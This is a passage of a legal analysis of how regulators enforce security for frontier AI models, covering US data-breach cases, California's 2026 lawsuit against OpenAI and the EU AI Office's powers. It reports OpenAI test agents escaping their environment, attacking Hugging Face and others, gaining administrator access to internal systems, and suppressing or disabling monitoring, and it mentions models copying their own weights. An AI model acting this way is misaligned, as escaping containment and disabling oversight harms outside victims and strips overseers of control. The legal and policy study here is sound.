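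An attorney general can weaken that argument by publishing expectations in advance. The Third Circuit gave some weight to a 2007 FTC guidebook and to earlier FTC complaints, one of which closely matched the allegations against Wyndham. It found settlement orders less useful, because they contain no admission of liability and mainly set out what one company must do in future. By that reasoning, other companies would learn more about the law from California's complaint against Illuminate than from the list of measures Illuminate accepted.

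### An order to be reasonable in *LabMD v. FTC*

Three years later another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down an FTC security order in *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018). LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. Someone had installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. As the Eleventh Circuit recounts, the program exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people. A security firm downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and the firm later arranged for the FTC to get the file. The FTC ordered LabMD to create a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

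The court held that this order was unenforceable. The order did not prohibit any specific act, but required LabMD to overhaul its whole programme to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness". The judges imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had not adopted some measure, "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, an equally qualified FTC expert would disagree, and the order would give the judge no basis for choosing between them. If the judge sided with the FTC on x, and later on "y" and "z", the court would end up managing LabMD's business.

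The court left the duty to have reasonable security in place. It assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's negligence had been an unfair practice, and suggested that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs might have been valid. Even if a state court adopted the same rule, an attorney general could still seek a penalty for past bad security, because a penalty doesn't require an order about future conduct. Judges and juries choose between disagreeing experts in ordinary negligence cases, where one side needs only to be more likely right than wrong, while punishing a company for disobeying an order requires clear and convincing proof.

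The LabMD ruling matters more when an attorney general wants a court to make a company fix its defences. Debevoise's *LabMD Beats FTC in Cybersecurity Appeal* (2018) noted that most of the FTC's existing data security orders had similar wording, and that the agency might have to tailor future ones to specific deficiencies. New York's settlement with Illuminate still requires a "reasonably designed" programme, but also specifies particular measures. California's 24-hour limit is even easier to enforce, because if a former employee's account stays open for a week, the state can prove the violation from two dates.

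An attorney general who wanted an equally clear order about model weights would have to know which measures to ask for, such as a second person's approval for every copy, so the office would need security experts before it drafted the order. A detailed order can also go out of date. New York dealt with this by letting Illuminate replace some listed measures with an equivalent, "widely adopted" one if the company's head of security approves the change in writing. The strongest defences of model weights may have no widely adopted equivalent.

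### Applying the breach cases to model weights

The data security laws in California and New York protect personal information, which model weights ordinarily are not. An attorney general could not simply sue over stolen weights under those laws, but could use the same kind of argument, though each step is harder with a frontier developer: identify what failed, show that the fix was well known and affordable, and point to other companies that had adopted it.

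Breach cases usually begin after someone has noticed harm. Wyndham learned of the second and third intrusions through complaints about its customers' cards. In the 23andMe breach of 2023, thieves offered customers' genetic data for sale. A spy who copies model weights has no reason to sell them publicly or delete anything, so the developer may never notice. If it does notice, the laws that make companies report breaches of personal data don't apply. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details about the company's technology. Executives told employees but not the public or the FBI, partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

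Attorneys general can also compare a breached company with thousands of others that hold personal data, and with published lists of controls. They can easily show, for example, that competent companies close the accounts of people who leave. Frontier AI developers are harder to compare because there are only a few, and they keep most of their security practices secret. Even if an attorney general learned what all of them do, the developers might all be doing too little. A judge can find a whole industry careless, but needs good evidence that the missing precaution was worth its cost. In 1932 a US federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs lacked them. The value of radios was simple to show, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about which defences would work against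 intelligence services.

The cost-benefit test from *Wyndham* is also harder to apply to the theft of AI models. The known cost of card fraud can be compared with the price of a firewall, but nobody can reliably estimate how likely a foreign state is to steal a particular model or how much damage would follow. A prosecutor who assumes a catastrophe can therefore justify almost any expense, while a developer can reply that the danger is speculative.

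These differences matter less if most intruders still get in through ordinary failures, and the breach cases suggest that many do. Illuminate had left a former employee's access open, and Wyndham had allowed a default password. In July 2026, 42 attorneys general settled their claims against 23andMe, which attackers had breached using passwords stolen from other sites. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Leads Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe* (2026), the company's failures included not requiring a second login step and not properly investigating a huge spike in login attempts. The states agreed on $150 million in claims but will recover only $18 million, because the company is bankrupt.

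Spies exploit the same weaknesses. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for Russian intelligence had guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step, then read senior executives' email. An attorney general could argue that a frontier developer should have closed such an account without first settling what would stop a foreign intelligence service.

The known cases are a biased sample, though, because careful intruders are less likely to be caught. They show that ordinary failures are often enough to let attackers in, but they can't show that government hackers would give up if a developer fixed all those failures. The breach settlements would give a court little help deciding which defences beyond the basics a developer should have had.

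## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over how it secures and monitors its models during testing. In July, experimental OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had left their test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), citing the BBC, reported that the suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident.

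Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI "failed to keep its models secure", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The case is about containment rather than stolen model weights.

### From the incident to the complaint

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack on it lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have stayed inside OpenAI's research environment. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) cites the complaint's figures of about 700 agents and 17,600 hostile actions. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told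 it about the attack days later. The company announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

In 2025, Bonta was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, under a binding agreement that included security commitments. One commitment was to have an internal committee review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relayed a Politico report.

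By early September 2026, California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On 30 September his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring whether the rest of the AI industry was complying with California law. It sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later.

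### Two claims under older laws

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the company, under two California laws that long predate frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The public nuisance law covers conditions that harm or endanger a large number of people.

| | Unfair competition | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|
| Main facts alleged | OpenAI promised secure test environments and robust monitoring, did not provide them, and broke its own policies | OpenAI's tests led to attacks on outside systems and could endanger anything connected to the internet |
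| What the state must show | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares |
| Relief sought | An order to change practices, surrender of profits, and civil penalties | An order to remove the danger |

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by describing its experimental tests as strictly controlled and constantly overseen. He claims that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. He also alleges that for these tests, OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that it includes in its public models.

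The safety allegations require a judgment about how much protection was enough. In the complaint's introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of lacking the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it could have known was flawed. The state cites no technical standard for test environments there. The implied standard resembles reasonable care: the more a developer knows about what its models can do, the stronger its containment and monitoring should be.

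Bonta can make that argument without specifying how much monitoring is enough. If hundreds of agents attack another company for more than two days and the developer finds out from the victim, the developer's monitoring is almost certainly inadequate. The state would have a harder case if OpenAI had spotted the escape after 20 minutes and stopped it after 40, because experts could disagree about whether a reasonable developer would have been faster.

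The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Headwaters Wire reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. The total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 losses of control once, and $88 million if it counted each of the 17,600 hostile actions. A court could also count misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the total was large because the company had made so many misleading communications.

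A court order to change OpenAI's practices may matter more than the money. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on 1 October, a decision it could make alone. If a court ordered specific safeguards, OpenAI would need the court's permission to drop them.

### Why the suit does not rest on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance law but not SB 53. The state could still invoke SB 53 indirectly, through the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices, or add a claim under it later.

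Pho (2026) gave a possible reason two months before the suit in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, arguing that SB 53 did not cover the incident. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called that a mistake. Pho's point is strongest for incident reporting, since SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The law's ban on misleading statements would also be awkward to use, because the state would have to connect OpenAI's assurances about its test environment to a catastrophe on the scale the law defines.

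SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks looks like a better fit for Bonta's claim about monitoring. According to Headwaters Wire, he alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. If the framework OpenAI published under SB 53 contains the same promise, breaking it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, compared with a maximum of $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law. But SB 53 lets Bonta, as Attorney General, seek only penalties, and he also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The older laws let him ask for such an order without first proving what a framework required.

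In August, OpenAI said California should amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed SB 53 before the incident, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. It could now argue in court that the legislature, not a judge applying a nuisance law, should write any new testing rules.

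### Where the state's facts came from

Much of the state's account comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cites an October disclosure that agents OpenAI used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta also cites a later OpenAI research report that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other facts came from outsiders. Hugging Face reported the July attack to OpenAI, and the California Attorney General says OpenAI and third parties have identified similar attacks since then.

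During the investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly reported only 27 incidents by the time of the suit, according to Hetzscholdt's *California sued OpenAI* (2026), a ChatGPT-written analysis of the complaint. If that is right, OpenAI told the office about more than 50 incidents it had not reported publicly. The analysis notes that the complaint does not establish that the incidents were equally serious, and some may have been brief escapes that harmed nobody.

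California's complaint says OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. The state concluded that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply", according to Headwaters Wire. None of the material, as described in the complaint, would let an engineer check how the test environment was built or who was watching it.

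A company that resists a subpoena can gain time, but it may also provoke a lawsuit, which gives the state stronger powers to investigate. In the lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's engineers under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. OpenAI can still contest how much it must hand over, and will probably ask the judge to keep sensitive security details secret.

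Eight lawyers make up the state's legal team on the complaint. The introduction quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI, but it doesn't cite an outside specialist who examined OpenAI's systems. The attorney general's office may have consulted specialists without naming them, since a complaint doesn't have to include expert evidence. At trial, the office would need specialists to explain, for example, which warning signs a competent security team would have acted on.

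The case shows that an attorney general can identify a serious failure quickly when the failure is public and its victim complains. It is weaker evidence that the office can judge a developer's defences before anything goes wrong. Bonta alleges that the true extent of the violations and the future risk is "unknown", and blames OpenAI's lack of transparency.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had worked constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. That is hard to reconcile with the state's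 claim that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. A judge could settle the dispute fairly easily by comparing the subpoenas with OpenAI's answers.

The argument about other labs is partly right. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court a few days before Bonta sued. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. One was a false report to the Philadelphia police. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also cites testimony to Congress by the evaluator METR that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

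If OpenAI's precautions were typical of the industry, that would be some evidence that they were reasonable, but the 1932 tugboat ruling shows that it would not be conclusive. Comparing itself to other labs could also hurt OpenAI, because if every major lab had identified the problem, it would be harder for OpenAI to claim that it could not have foreseen the attack.

Bonta has tried to rebut another defence in advance, that the agents acted on their own. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said at a press conference (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). OpenAI did not rely on that defence in its reply to Boone, and it would be a weak one because OpenAI chose which models to test, which safeguards to remove and where to run the tests.

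California normally gives a defendant 30 days after receiving a lawsuit to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer is due in mid-December at the earliest. OpenAI can then ask the judge to dismiss the claims before anyone examines the evidence.

### Whether the claims can succeed

The deception claim is probably the state's safest. An attorney general suing under the Unfair Competition Law has to show that statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that anyone relied on them or lost money. The claim will depend mainly on how specific OpenAI's statements were. A court can compare a promise of constant oversight with the company's records, whereas a promise to take safety seriously is closer to sales talk. OpenAI might also argue that its customers bought a released product and did not care how it tested unreleased models. That argument is plausible for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan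 holidays, but less so for a business that connects OpenAI's agents to its own systems.

Bonta would have more to prove if he also argued that the tests themselves were an unfair practice. One standard California courts use weighs the harm a practice causes against the reasons for it, much as the federal court did in the *Wyndham* hotel case. OpenAI has a good reason to remove some safeguards during tests, because otherwise it cannot find out what a model is capable of. But that reason doesn't justify a poorly contained test environment. The state could accept the need for dangerous tests and still argue that OpenAI should have contained them better, or waited until it could.

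The nuisance claim is the most uncertain. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous. But in 2021 a California trial judge rejected a nuisance case against several opioid makers, because the local governments that sued had not shown that misleading marketing caused medically inappropriate prescriptions. Causation should be easier to prove against OpenAI, because its own agents carried out the attack.

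The state will have more trouble showing harm to the public at large, because breaking into one company's systems mainly harms that company and its users. Bonta therefore relies partly on later discoveries, including attacks on public information websites and on foreign government databases holding health information, and partly on what could happen next. He says any product that depends on a computer or an internet connection "could be at risk". A judge may worry that this very broad theory would turn almost any software company with poor security into a public nuisance, although few software companies run experiments that can break into strangers' computers.

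To get an order governing OpenAI's future conduct, Bonta also has to show that the danger continues or is likely to return. The additional incidents help, but OpenAI and others "identified" some of them after July, and those may have happened before OpenAI improved its safeguards. If the danger continues, the state will have to specify what OpenAI should do about it. An order to use adequate safeguards would invite the objection that defeated the federal order against LabMD. A more useful order might require OpenAI to cut a test environment's network access automatically when an agent leaves it, and to report each escape to the state within a fixed time.

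### Other states and private plaintiffs

A coalition of other attorneys general has also written to demand more transparency from OpenAI about the incident, arguing that the company may have violated state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October over harm from ChatGPT's conversations with users, not over security. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. States could share security experts in the same way, which would help offices that cannot afford their own. The Federal Trade Commission could also act nationally under the power over unfair practices that it used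 against Wyndham.

The nonprofits' suit could also lead to a ruling, but private plaintiffs can seek a court order under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The Attorney General doesn't have to meet that condition, so Bonta's case is less likely to fail before a judge considers the safeguards.

### What a ruling could mean for stolen weights

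A ruling on deception would be the most directly relevant to weight security. If OpenAI is liable for misleading the public about how it contains its models, a developer that falsely claims to protect its weights against foreign governments could be liable for the same reason. The attorney general would still need evidence that the claim was false.

A ruling that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate would help much less in a case about stolen model weights. If a foreign intelligence service bribed an employee to copy the weights, the developer could blame both of them, and the court would have to decide whether the developer should have foreseen the bribe and guarded against it. OpenAI has no such outsider to blame for the Hugging Face incident. A nuisance claim would also be harder to make if the thief had not yet used the weights, because the state could point only to possible future harm.

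One allegation is more relevant to weight security. Bonta alleges that groups of experimental agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to Hetzscholdt's ChatGPT-written analysis, these included systems for deploying models, storing credentials and controlling access. A human intruder with the same access might have been able to reach the weights. If the court examines how the agents got that access, it may have to decide whether OpenAI's internal access controls were good enough, and its reasoning could also apply to a thief. But because the alleged attackers were OpenAI's own models, the court would not have to decide how well a developer must defend itself against a foreign state.

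A ruling in the case would bind California's trial courts only if it were a published decision on appeal, so other judges in the state would not have to follow a decision by the San Francisco trial court. If OpenAI settles, as Illuminate and Wyndham did, there will be no ruling for other courts to follow.

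## How the EU AI Office can examine a developer's security

The EU AI Office starts with more information than California's Attorney General, who does not automatically see the security details that a developer redacts from the framework it publishes under SB 53. Most of the largest developers have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to sending the Office an unredacted description of their defences when they release a new systemic-risk model. If the description is not enough, the Office can demand more documents and examine the model. The European Commission can also impose fines far above California's. But the Office has much less power to check a developer's buildings, staff and internal networks, where many thefts would start.

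### How the Code fills out "adequate"

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. Signatories to the Code of Practice undertake to keep the risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft "acceptable" (final text reproduced online in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*). Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them.

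The developer then writes a "Security Goal", which names the attackers its defences should stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The goal must also reflect the model's current and expected capabilities, so a developer training a much more capable model may have to plan for stronger attackers.

The drafters defined the first group, non-state external threats, as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target. This definition closely follows RAND's description of the criminal groups that an SL3 system should stop. The opponent in the draft SL5 standard has about a hundred times as many people and a thousand times as much money.

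The Code defines insider threats to include disloyal employees, spies who get themselves hired, and AI models that copy their own weights. The state laws don't make clear whether software can be a "party" to a theft, but the Code's definition resolves that question for signatories.

Foreign intelligence services could count only as "other expected threat actors", and the Code does not define "expected". A developer whose model can find flaws in widely used software would struggle to argue that no government would want to steal the model. But the developer would still have to decide whether to plan for a government's routine hacking or for one of its top-priority operations. The Code requires defences that meet the goal, and RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could reliably stop the top-priority operations. Developers therefore have a reason to assume a less capable government attacker.

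An appendix to the Code lists measures for meeting the goal. The Office could check some of them largely from records:

- a registry of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption with at least 256-bit security
- a check at least every six months of who and what may access the weights
- background checks on people who have or might get access to unreleased weights.

Other measures in the Code don't specify an amount, such as the requirement that developers limit how many people can reach the weights through less protected interfaces. Under SB 53, a company that approves access for 600 people may be keeping its promise. The AI Office could argue that 600 is too many to achieve the Code's stated objective of reducing the risk from insiders and compromised accounts.

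A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase measures in as a model becomes more capable. It has to test its defences, including by having people attack them and by testing the integrity of its staff. The list includes regular outside reviews, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate". The developer makes that judgement first, and a company with a weak security team may not notice that it needs outside help.

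The security commitment does not cover a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. As downloadable models improve, the commitment will stop covering developers' older models.

### Who can dispute the choice of attackers

The developer chooses which attackers its security must withstand, but it has to justify that choice in a Model Report to the AI Office. According to Zacherl's copy of the Code, the report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures and how they meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's. If the developer replaced a listed measure, it must explain why the substitute works.

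The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. For its most capable models, a developer must generally send an update every six months. The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it. That exception could matter for American companies, because classified warnings about foreign hackers may be the best evidence of which attackers to expect.

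The Office can reject the developer's choice by arguing that the company should have expected a stronger attacker. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Office to a systemic risk or ask the Commission to demand information. Companies that build products on a model can complain about breaches of the security duty through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They have to give reasons, but a company that rents access to a model rarely knows how the developer guards the weights. The developer can challenge a Commission decision against it in the EU's courts.

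A model's weights are worth stealing as soon as training has produced something useful, which may be months before the model is released and the Office receives its Model Report. Until then, the Office has the developer's general safety framework, which needs to contain only a "high-level description" of the developer's measures. A model that the developer uses only internally may never have a Model Report.

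### Signing the Code, or proving compliance without it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains all the commitments discussed here. Meta is not on the list, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls it the most prominent developer not to sign.

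In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) promised signatories of the Code "increased trust" and said it would focus on whether they follow it. It may also reduce a fine if the company carried out its commitments. But signing does not prove that a developer's security is adequate, and under the Code's own terms, even following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A formal European standard would give developers more protection, because a company that followed it would be presumed to comply with the law.

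A company that has not signed the Code must tell the Office what it does instead and explain why that is enough. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis", which compares the company's measures with the Code's. So a non-signatory without a registry of its weights would have to explain how it tracks copies of them, much as a signatory would. In practice, the Code is therefore the benchmark for everyone, although non-signatories have not agreed to its deadlines or to the regular unredacted reports. The Commission warns that they may get more requests for information as a result.

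Developers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the duty for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, according to Wilson Sonsini. This delay should matter less for security than for other duties, because a developer is likely to protect its old and new weights with many of the same defences.

### Five days to report a breach

Under the Code, a signatory must send the Office an initial report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. These are presumably calendar days, since the drafters wrote "business days" elsewhere. According to Zacherl's copy of the glossary, exfiltration of weights includes access or transfer by an "unauthorised actor" as well as by the model itself, so the deadline covers theft by a spy.

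A signatory in Europe must report the theft of a model within five days even if nobody has been hurt, whereas SB 53 requires no report if a foreign agent copies a model and does nothing with it. The signatory's initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analyzing the cause within 60 days after that.

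The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, whether or not they signed the Code. In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets this to include serious security breaches and the theft of model weights. The guidelines do not bind the EU's courts, and a non-signatory might dispute this interpretation because the Act's definition of a serious incident lists harms such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious damage to property. The Commission would answer that a theft undermines the developer's duties to limit systemic risk and protect the model, so the Office needs to know about it before the harm occurs.

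### Informal talks and formal requests

The Office still prefers to start with informal technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission predicts in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that these dialogues will, if anything, intensify now that it has formal powers.

Informal talks can help the Office examine security. Engineers can explain a complicated system more quickly than lawyers can describe it in writing, and a company may admit a weakness more readily if it isn't yet defending itself against a fine. But the Act does not clearly penalise a misleading answer given in such talks, so a formal request is the safest way for the Office to put legal pressure on a company to answer accurately.

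Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents that developers must keep under the Act, and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. For the security of model weights, that could include access logs, network diagrams, the results of past penetration tests and a list of everyone who can copy the weights. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for the company, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

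A request must specify the information required, so the Office has to know what to ask for. It also has to rely on what the company knows about itself. Suppose the Office asks for the access logs of the main server that stores the weights. The company could answer truthfully and completely without disclosing a copy that a researcher left on a less protected machine and forgot. Asking for the registry of all copies would be better, but the registry would also omit that copy if the researcher never recorded it.

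### Getting into the model

The Office can also evaluate the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

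The article mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission interprets this as allowing it to demand access to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the state of the system while the model is running. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical or other limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The regulation has been in force since 10 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes.

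On paper, the Commission's access is stronger than the access Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside groups such as METR, because those companies decide how much their evaluators can see, while a developer that refuses the Commission risks a fine. However, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand a model's weights out of general interest.

The Commission can also make a developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This makes sense when testing a model's behaviour, because a developer that can see the test questions could train the model to pass. It is riskier in a security examination, because logs are one of the main ways to detect theft, and an attacker who stole an evaluator's password could copy files through an account that nobody was watching.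 Having someone independent of the developer keep the logs would be safer than having none.

#### Choosing the experts

The European Commission can choose experts through an open call, put them on a standing list for later use, hire them through ordinary EU procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. It must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with a developer, and the expert's contracts with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. The experts declare their interests, and the Commission checks how well they protect confidential information. A developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

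These rules protect against the conflicts of interest that worry critics of private auditors, but they also make it harder to find people to appoint. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire all had agreements with OpenAI in 2026. Their staff know more than most outsiders about how a frontier developer works, but their contracts would count against them even in an evaluation of a different company. The Commission must take such contracts into account, though it could still appoint them if it found no better candidates. None of the four specialises in weight security, so the Commission might do better with people who test the defences of banks or telephone networks and have never worked for an AI company.

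### Whether the power extends to networks, staff and buildings

Article 92 allows evaluations "of the general-purpose AI model". Studying a model reveals very little about whether an administrator can steal a copy, so it matters whether the Office can also examine the developer.

There is a decent argument that an evaluation can cover the developer's physical infrastructure, at least in part. One stated purpose of an evaluation is to assess whether the developer has met its obligations, which under Article 55 include protecting the model's physical infrastructure. An evaluation that ignored the infrastructure could not show whether the developer had done so. The European Commission's text of Recital 115 also lists "cyber and physical access controls" among the ways to protect a model, and the 2026 regulation expressly mentions hosting infrastructure.

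A developer would reply that the legislators wrote "model" when they could have written "company". The Commission may use an implementing regulation to specify the details of a power, but not to enlarge it. Even the regulation's wording is fairly narrow. "Infrastructure used for hosting" clearly covers the servers that run the model, but may not cover the office network, the system that issues employees' passwords, or the backups. Access to a server is also different from permission to attack it, and testers who tried to break in without clear permission would take a serious legal risk.

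The Office would find it even harder to examine a developer's staff vetting or the security of its buildings, because neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions interviewing employees or inspecting premises. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets the Commission enter a platform's offices, so EU legislators had a precedent if they had wanted to include that power. The Office also supervises certain products that developers build on their own models, and EU product-safety inspectors can visit business premises, but it would be a stretch to use product inspections to check how a company protects its model weights.

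The Office can overcome some of these limits by requesting documents, since Article 91 covers any information it needs to assess compliance. For example, it could demand the company's vetting policy and the number of people with access to the weights who have never had a background check.

| What the Office wants to check | Most likely route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its weights | Evaluation | The Office must consult the AI Board and show why it needs the access |
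| Servers that host the model | Evaluation | Access may not include permission to attack them |
| Internal networks and backups | Request for information | The company writes the answers |
| Staff vetting | Request for information | No express power to interview employees |
| Offices and data centres | Request for information, or a visit by invitation | No express power to inspect |

Inspections are also harder because many of the relevant buildings are in the United States, where EU officials could not force entry even if the Act allowed it. Some belong to cloud companies, but Article 91 lets the Commission question only the provider of the model concerned. The Office might ask a developer to arrange a visit or to obtain the cloud company's records. If the developer refused the visit, the Office could treat the refusal as a reason to ask more questions, but probably not as a violation.

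### Making a developer fix its security

Christoph describes the next power as a way to make a developer comply with its obligations. Under the relevant clause of the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. The clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duty, so it is harder to apply to security cases.

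To require better security, the Commission would have to use the next clause, which covers measures to reduce a risk. That clause applies only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. If a developer's own documents showed that former employees could still access the weights, the violation would be clear, but the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model before it could require the company to close those employees' accounts. It could still fine the company for the violation, though most companies would close the accounts well before being fined.

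The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation first, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". Withdrawal is a powerful threat, but it does little about theft, because the weights remain on the developer's servers, as easy to steal as before, and anyone who has already stolen them still has a copy.

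Under the 2026 regulation, the European Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act protects. It needs only an initial finding that the developer appears to have broken the law. Articles 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators never granted.

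A negotiated commitment may be more useful for weight security. If a developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the formal version of the Office's talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding against them. A developer might commit to having two people approve every copy of the weights. This commitment would be as easy to check as California's 24-hour limit in the Illuminate settlement, and the engineers who know the system would have helped to write it.

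The drawback of commitments is that they specify what one company will do but leave open what the law required. If the company breaches a commitment, the Commission can reopen the proceedings. It is less clear whether the Commission can fine the company for the breach itself, since the Act refers to failing to comply with a "measure requested", and the company offered the commitment.

### How large the fines can be

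Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The limit under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

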